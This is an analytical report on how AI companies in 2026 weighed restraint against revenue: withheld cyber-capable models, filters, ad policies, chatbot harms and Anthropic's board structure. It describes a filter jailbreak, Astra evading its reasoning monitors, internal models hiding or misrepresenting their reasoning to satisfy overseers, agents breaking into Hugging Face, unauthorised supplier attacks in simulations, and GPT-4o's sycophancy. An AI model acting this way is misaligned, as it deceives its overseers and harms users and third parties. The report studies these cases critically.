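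Project Glasswing, the restricted programme, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft got access even though they compete with Anthropic, presumably because many other organisations depend on their systems.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. But finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maker fixes it and they install the fix, which can take months. A smaller company outside the programme depended on its suppliers being in it.

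### From restricted access to general release

On June 9, two months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model with different filters. Fable 5's filters pass sensitive requests to Opus 4.8. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. The filter against copying serves Anthropic's business interests as well as safety.

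Anthropic admitted that the filters would block many harmless requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry. It preferred to release the model early with overly broad filters rather than wait until it could make them more precise. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but found none. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did make some progress towards one in a short test.

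The release was consistent with what Anthropic had said in April, when it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. But Anthropic also decided when the safeguards were strong enough, and it did so while a rival was already selling a comparable model.

Security professionals outside Glasswing waited longer for a model with fewer filters. On October 6, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic opened an expanded programme that let them apply for one of three levels of access, including access to the latest version of Mythos.

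The US government briefly imposed more caution than Anthropic thought necessary. In June, it issued an export order that led Anthropic to take both models offline. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic responded with a marginal risk argument, that less capable models it had tested, including some from other developers, could find the same flaws.

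Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter to reassure the government, and it blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupted more of its paying customers' harmless programming work.

### How soon rivals caught up

Anthropic's head start was short. On April 30, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on an undefended company network. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale.

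The gap may have been even smaller. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from the user. If that is right, Mythos added less to what experts could already do, though it could still have added a lot for people who lacked the skill to guide the smaller model.

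GPT-5.5 was a substitute, but it had limits too, because OpenAI had been adding safeguards against cyber misuse to its models since February. In June OpenAI offered a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to verified defenders. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of cyber skills, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. By then both companies were selling a filtered model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted customers. This could be a race to the top, but both companies also had a commercial reason to serve security firms, which are good customers.

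### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales when it announced Glasswing. At its second-quarter pace, the company took in about $8 billion in two months, the length of the delay. If selling a filtered Mythos to everyone from the start would have raised revenue by 10%, waiting cost the company about $800 million. The 10% is only an assumption, but at that rate even a short delay could cost more than the Pentagon contract was worth.

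The true cost could have been much lower, because Anthropic might have lacked the computing power to serve everyone in April and had to ration the model anyway. It was still short of capacity in June, when it planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge separately for it until capacity increased.

Anthropic also gave its partners up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The free usage probably cost it less than $100 million, because that figure is based on what Anthropic charges, not what it spends on computing. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later each cost $10 and $50 for the same amounts.

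The safeguards continued to cost money after the general release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that keeping business customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was introducing new versions of Fable and Mythos to answer complaints about price, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests. Better filters can reduce those refusals without helping attackers, but the complaints also give a company a reason to loosen filters that work.

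### OpenAI's first "Critical" models

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August, when it announced on the 7th that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

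OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. This requirement is weaker than it may sound, because writing down a standard can take much less time than meeting it. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

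OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company continued some work on Astra but paused the activities that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. It had already paused some training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Four days after restarting that run, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for a release.

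OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to customers in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and then to subscribers and businesses, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Ordinary users could have the model check code for security problems, but OpenAI limited the more dangerous work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend that access to more defenders later.

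By November OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "Critical" as well. OpenAI now sells models with that rating after adding filters, although the rating once seemed to mean that development might stop.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Spam and fake news | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| First warning | February 2019 | April 7, 2026 | August 7, 2026 |
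| Public release | November 2019 | June 9, 2026, as Fable 5 | From September 3, 2026 |
| Wait | 9 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Limits after release | None | Filters, with Mythos for vetted users | Filters, with advanced cyber work for vetted users |

The wait got shorter as the feared harm got worse. Filters explain part of this, because OpenAI could not filter GPT-2 after publishing its weights. Competition probably explains some of the rest. The one-month figure for Astra is uncertain, because OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have released the model.

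OpenAI's sales recovered that quarter despite a short delay, and in August the company looked more cautious than its main rival, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But OpenAI was reacting partly to an embarrassing accident, and the reputation argument predicts caution when everyone knows which company caused the harm.

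It is less clear that Astra was ready. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. In one set of tests, it refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) conceded that Astra was harder to monitor. Astra had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI checks for signs of bad behaviour, and could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to try.

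On September 28, less than four weeks after the release began, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two organisations used different tests, so both results could be right. Still, the outside tester found this increase after OpenAI had judged its own model safe enough to sell.

### Is withholding a model just publicity?

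Anthropic now faces the accusation that OpenAI faced over GPT-2, that calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its power to customers and investors. Reports about Mythos in March lowered the share prices of cybersecurity firms before Anthropic announced anything, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). Glasswing then associated Anthropic with some of the world's largest companies, many of which could become bigger customers, and set a price two and a half times what Fable 5 would cost.

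The timing also invites suspicion. The Next Web noted that within two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings about AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares. If OpenAI could sell a model as capable as Mythos to everyone in April, perhaps Anthropic could have sold Mythos that widely too, with suitable filters.

But independent tests confirmed the abilities were real. In February AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it later found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend. In December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but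 GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

Some employees also seem more frightened in private than their companies sound in public. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the fear of AI killing everyone was "not a marketing stunt", and he had no obvious reason to advertise a company he was leaving. He said that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

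These tests don't establish Anthropic's motives, because a real danger can also make good publicity. What the company gave up is better evidence. A company that wanted only attention could have announced Mythos in April and sold a lightly filtered version the same week. Anthropic waited two months while a rival sold a similar model, then released Fable 5 with filters that irritated paying customers. Publicity about danger is also risky, because a government that has heard how dangerous a model is may react strongly to a small failure in its safeguards. The June export order may be an example.

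The charge of seeking publicity fits GPT-2 better than Mythos, since OpenAI got attention in 2019 without giving up any sales. Publicity probably reduced the cost of holding back Mythos, and a company is more likely to repeat restraint that benefits it. But when an equally serious danger would make a company look careless rather than impressive, publicity gives it no reason to hold the model back, or even to tell anyone about the danger.

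### Models that employees think are too dangerous to release

By late November the disagreement had moved to unreleased models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

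Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies permanently. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited a recent model whose training Anthropic had delayed to improve security.

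The sources were anonymous, and people who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so the account cannot show how common these fears are. Its technical claims are more credible because OpenAI had already publicly admitted a milder version of one of them, that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. Neither company denied in its reply that it had models it did not yet know how to release safely.

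### Why an unreleased model still brings profit and risk

A company that withholds a model loses the sales but can keep most of the other benefits by using the model internally. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which it used heavily alongside Mythos 5 to write code, carry out long tasks and generate data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 may not be an example of restraint, since Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental models that it never intends to release, but it does show that a company can benefit from a model it doesn't sell.

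A company can make money later from a model it uses only internally, because a model that speeds up research helps it build its next product sooner. The company can also sell what the model produces. Mills describes a proposal to offer the benefits of the strongest models through products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers the models themselves. An unreleased Claude model had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years.

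Withholding a model from the public does little to slow the race between companies. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team gives up speed to be safe, but a company that still uses its best model internally keeps its speed. It may even increase its lead, because rivals can't train their models on the answers of a model they can't use. If employees persuaded rival companies to stop public releases but not internal use, criminals would have fewer tools, but the race could continue as before.

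A model used only internally can also cause harm without any criminal's help. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, and no customer had asked them to attack anyone. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it was then using for its public products, which were stronger than those for its own researchers, would have prevented the incident.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more of its internal work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and says the wider security changes brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. A company that only kept its models off the market would avoid most of this expense and delay, but its own researchers' work would remain as dangerous as before.

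## What do companies sell and advertise when users bear the harm?

Chatbot companies make money from the same ordinary conversations that can harm vulnerable users. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening is more likely to keep paying for it, and sees more advertisements if it carries them. A company that wants to protect vulnerable users may have to make its product less appealing to some of its keenest customers.

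### How training for approval can cause harm

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a company can build a harmful product by accident. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

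The weight on each signal can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer's score | Flattering answer's score | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.66 | Honesty |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | Flattery |

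In this invented example, training starts to favour flattery once approval counts for more than about 43% of the score, although nobody at the company asked for a flattering model. OpenAI believes something similar happened to GPT-4o, when several changes that each looked useful alone combined to weaken the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.

The company then tries the new model on a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. A harmful model can easily pass this test. Someone whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may well press thumbs-up, and any harm may take weeks to appear. If the harm affects one user in a thousand, average ratings and usage will hardly change.

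Other product choices can also increase the harm to users. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can keep returning to a user's fixed idea. OpenAI has seen memory increase flattery in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. A humanlike manner encourages people to confide in the chatbot and come back to it.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that people were slightly less keen to reuse a more flattering chatbot. But a company that tunes its product to the average user can still harm the minority who become attached to it.

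### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

OpenAI finished releasing the update that made ChatGPT flatter users on April 25, 2025. Some of its expert testers had warned that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and users in the trial liked the model, so the company launched it anyway. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

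Pressure from users and the press had led OpenAI to reverse course within three days. The reversal was also easy, because OpenAI had the old version ready and few people had had time to grow attached to the new one. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests looked good.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many people protested that they had lost a companion or a writing partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. This was not the version it had withdrawn in April, but many users still found it warmer than GPT-5. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

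OpenAI had a reasonable case for restoring the model. Adults had suddenly lost something they valued, without warning, and a loss like that can distress a vulnerable person. But the people most upset by the removal probably included some of those most dependent on the model, so their protests were a poor guide to whether the model was good for them.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults because he wanted it to "treat adult users like adults", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. The feature might have won subscribers, and xAI was already in the market with Grok, which TechSpot notes was known for its "Spicy" mode and looser limits.

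OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic "adult mode" twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The advisers had warned about unhealthy emotional attachment. Age-verification failures could have let millions of minors see explicit content, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026).

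OpenAI gave up possible revenue when it retreated from explicit chats, but it's hard to say how much of that decision was restraint. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. TechSpot reports a more ordinary reason, that OpenAI was refocusing on other products, which was also why it closed its Sora video app that week. The age checks might have forced a delay anyway. Investors also objected, although they usually appear in this debate as the people pushing for growth. Some of them seem to have thought that a scandal would cost more than erotica could earn.

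### Grok's sexualised images

Most of the people Grok harmed were not the users giving it instructions. From late December 2025, users of X told Grok to undress women in photographs posted by other people, and it published many of the results as public replies. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

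The scandal didn't drive Grok's users away. The data firm Apptopia put Grok's share of the US chatbot market at 17.8% in January 2026, up from 14% in December. That share had been climbing for a year, so the images may not have caused the rise. But a company watching only its usage would have seen no reason to stop.

Governments gave xAI a reason to restrict Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it on January 10 and 11. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, followed by California's attorney general on January 14 and the European Commission on January 26.

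On January 9, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images, but it also meant X was charging for the ability to make them. On January 14, X said it would stop all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised images in many cases.

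The European Union went further by banning AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. EU legislators added the ban to the AI Act, the bloc's main AI law, through an amendment that came into force in July. The ban itself took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. That was eleven months after X changed Grok, so the ban can't explain that change. The ban is useful because it also covers companies that care less about bad press, and stops them from picking up the customers that a more careful company turns away.

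### Character.AI's ban on chat for under-18s

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many teenagers used it for hours at a time. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. Other families sued in 2025, and that September the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies about how their chatbots affect children.

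On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. It reduced their daily chat time in stages until then and offered them other features, such as interactive stories. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its users, but it was withdrawing its central product from all of them, and some would have become paying adults.

Lawsuits and regulators did more to change Character.AI's behavior than its customers did, because the teenagers who used it most were the least inclined to leave. The ban came a year after Garcia's lawsuit, and it didn't protect the company from claims over its past conduct. On January 8, 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm, accusing Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*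 (2026) reports.

| Case | What the company did | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Began withdrawing it within three days | Users and press |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Restored it within days | Paying users |
| ChatGPT adult mode | Shelved it after five months | Staff, advisers and investors |
| Grok images | Restricted them after about three weeks | Governments and press |
| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for minors after a year of lawsuits | Courts and regulators |

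### The states' case against OpenAI

More states took legal action after Kentucky sued. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Altman personally as a defendant. The state alleges negligence, a defective product and deceptive trade practices. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the defendants had "chosen profit over public safety", according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. New York and California led the investigation, whose topics include how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*.

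On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI. They allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. They also say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving AI until the company can show that the models share human values.

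OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter limits and parental controls. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). That is reassuring about most teenagers, but the average would also be about 15 minutes if 1% of them spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent about 12 minutes.

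OpenAI's own account of the April update supports part of each side's story. The flattery was unintended, which weakens Florida's allegation that OpenAI designed it. But OpenAI chose to train on users' approval, and it launched the update because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts.

The suits rely on consumer protection law, which could help where reputation can't. Families often struggle to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, but a state that accuses a company of misleading the public about safety can usually seek penalties without proving what caused each injury. The sums can be large. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. That is about five months of OpenAI's revenue.

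After settling, Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar safeguards, Levy reports. OpenAI also asked the states for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company that has to pay for protections has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies had already started to change their practices by May, before any state had sued OpenAI.

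### Anthropic's campaign against ads in chatbots

Companies can also sell restraint as a feature. In February 2026 Anthropic released four commercials mocking ads in chatbot conversations and ran two of them during the Super Bowl. In one, a young man asks a personal trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, then slips in a discount code for shoe insoles. The tagline, according to Fortune (2026), was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

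Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes a serious case against ads in chatbots. People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, and they may not be able to tell whether a recommendation has a commercial motive. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant that earns money from ads has a reason to look for something to sell them. Anthropic adds that even ads kept clearly separate from the chatbot's answers would give the company a reason to keep people talking, although the most useful conversation may be short.

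Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had already promised never to run ads like those. He was right about the format, since OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) had said three weeks earlier that ads would appear below the answers with clear labels and would not affect what ChatGPT told people. OpenAI also said it would keep ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and from users it believed to be under 18. These limits address most of what the commercials showed, but they do much less to reduce the incentive to keep people talking.

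### Why OpenAI sells ads

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they widen access. Altman wrote that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than Americans use Claude at all, and that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026). Ads help pay for free users' computing, so people who can't afford a subscription can still use ChatGPT. Anthropic largely leaves this benefit out of its argument, though it has a free version of Claude and says it may offer cheaper plans.

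The other reason for the ads is financial. Storyboard18 reports that Altman once called ads a "last resort", but when he introduced them, he cited the immense cost of running AI systems. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) also connects the ads to a possible sale of shares.

By August 31, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That was only about 2% of the company's revenue, or roughly $1 a year for each of its billion weekly users. Subscribers to ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan in the United States, pay $96 a year and also see ads.

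Advertising revenue depends on the number of users, the ads each one sees and the price of an ad. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price has already fallen from $60 to $25 per thousand views. OpenAI must therefore show 2.4 times as many ads to earn the same amount. Stan asks whether ChatGPT could make $100 billion a year from ads by 2030. With two billion users and a price of $25, each user would have to see between five and six ads a day. Unless OpenAI raised its prices, it would need people to use ChatGPT often.

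In March, OpenAI said that users rarely dismissed ads and that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. OpenAI chose those measures itself, and they would not show whether people were becoming too dependent on the product. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system that picks the ads runs separately from the one that writes the answers, although a language model still reads the conversation to find suitable ads. The separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence an answer, but it does not affect how long OpenAI wants the conversation to last.

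### When does a promise not to advertise bind a company?

Anthropic says that "Claude will remain ad-free", but in the same announcement it leaves room to change the policy, promising to be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision. The version of its commercial that aired on television committed it to even less. According to AIChief, Anthropic replaced "But not to Claude" with a general statement that conversations with AI are no place for ads.

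The promise has also cost Anthropic very little so far, and it mostly describes how the company already makes money. In late February, Claude's mobile audience was one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's. At that ratio, ads earning OpenAI's revenue per user would have brought Anthropic about $17 million a year, or 0.1% of its revenue in the third quarter alone. Even if Claude's audience has since grown tenfold, the figure would be only 1%. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no advertising business in the company's October prospectus, which shows revenue from usage fees and subscriptions.

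It is good marketing for the same reason. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, argued that OpenAI could not easily answer the campaign because it needed ads to meet its growth targets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam*). Forgoing ads cost Anthropic little compared with what it would have cost OpenAI.

Publicity makes the promise somewhat more credible. Anthropic spent millions of dollars telling a huge television audience about it, and would waste much of that money by going back on it. In the reputation model, such spending helps keep a seller honest. A reversal would also be obvious to every user on the first day, unlike a weakened filter. But the money is already spent, and to deter a reversal, the embarrassment would have to outweigh whatever ads could earn by then, which could be a lot if Claude ever had a billion free users.

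The law is more effective against false claims about the present than against abandoned plans for the future. If Anthropic put ads in Claude while still advertising it as ad-free, a state could sue it for deceiving consumers. If Anthropic announced the change first, the state's case would be much weaker, unless the company had never meant to keep its promise to stay ad-free or had written that promise into its contracts with subscribers.

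By that standard, one of OpenAI's promises may be more binding than Anthropic's. OpenAI says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That is a claim about its current conduct, which a court could compare with the company's internal targets. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI can pursue that goal without breaking its promise about time, because getting people to come back every day differs from keeping them longer, though a vulnerable user might not notice the difference.

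## Can a company's ownership structure protect restraint from investors?

Anthropic can drop its promise to keep Claude free of ads whenever the people who run the company decide to. Investors who want more revenue can pressure them to do so by suing the directors, voting them out, or refusing to provide more money. A company can choose a legal form and share structure that make lawsuits and hostile votes much less effective, but it can't force investors to provide more money.

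### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's commercial arm. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

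The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. They meet the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgement would approve it. A board that held back a risky model for six months would easily pass this test, but a board that released it usually would too. The duty therefore allows restraint but seldom requires it.

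Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they are also the people who profit most when the company ignores the public benefit. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares, so even a small fund could qualify. A hospital that criminals had attacked with Claude's help could not sue, because the directors owe it no duty under these rules.

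Anthropic accepts part of this criticism in *The Long Term Benefit Trust*. It explains that its legal form lets directors weigh the public interest, for example when deciding whether to release a model, but does not make them directly accountable for doing so.

Delaware also requires the company to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort rather than results. A stockholder who suspected the company of neglecting the public would learn little from them.

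The legal form is more useful to a cautious board that wants to defend itself. Directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions and a board can usually argue that caution protects the company's reputation. That argument fails when restraint costs stockholders money. In the earlier example of a model that was profitable to release despite the risk of $1 trillion in damage, a public benefit corporation's board could openly refuse to release it for the sake of everyone else.

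### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table combines information from the cover of Anthropic's October prospectus with details of the final version (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
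|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' majority in the general vote lets them choose the other three directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that selling more Class A shares does not dilute that majority. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to insulate its founders from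 outside shareholders. It has largely succeeded, because even an investor who bought every Class A share could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust started with less power than it has now. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for it to elect a growing number of directors. The trust has room for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic states in the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they elect.

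Anthropic's board can check the trust's power. One of the trust's four directors is "designated", according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trust nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote.

The company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require the committee to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. The exemption has allowed a founder to help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice of director.

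### When the trust's directors want to wait

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $1 billion a month. The trust's four directors want to test it for another three months, while the founders' three directors want to sell it now.

The disagreement has to reach the board first, and it might not. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Kevin Frazier said he had not seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on such a release. Anthropic's safety framework requires board approval for only some Risk Reports.

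If the trust's directors hear about the release in time, they can vote to delay it and win by 4 to 3. The founders' 50.1% would not let them overturn the vote, because stockholders don't vote on product launches and the founders could replace only their own three directors. Anthropic would postpone about $3 billion in sales.

However, the trust loses its majority if it loses a single vote.

| Situation | Vote for and against delay | Likely result |
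|---|---|---|
| All four trust directors agree | 4–3 | Delay |
| One of the trust's seats is empty | 3–3 | Release, if the chief executive can break ties |
| The designated director sides with the founders | 3–4 | Release, unless the trust replaces that director first |

Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026 and had not been replaced by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. His seat was still empty in late October. The charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so for at least five months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board.

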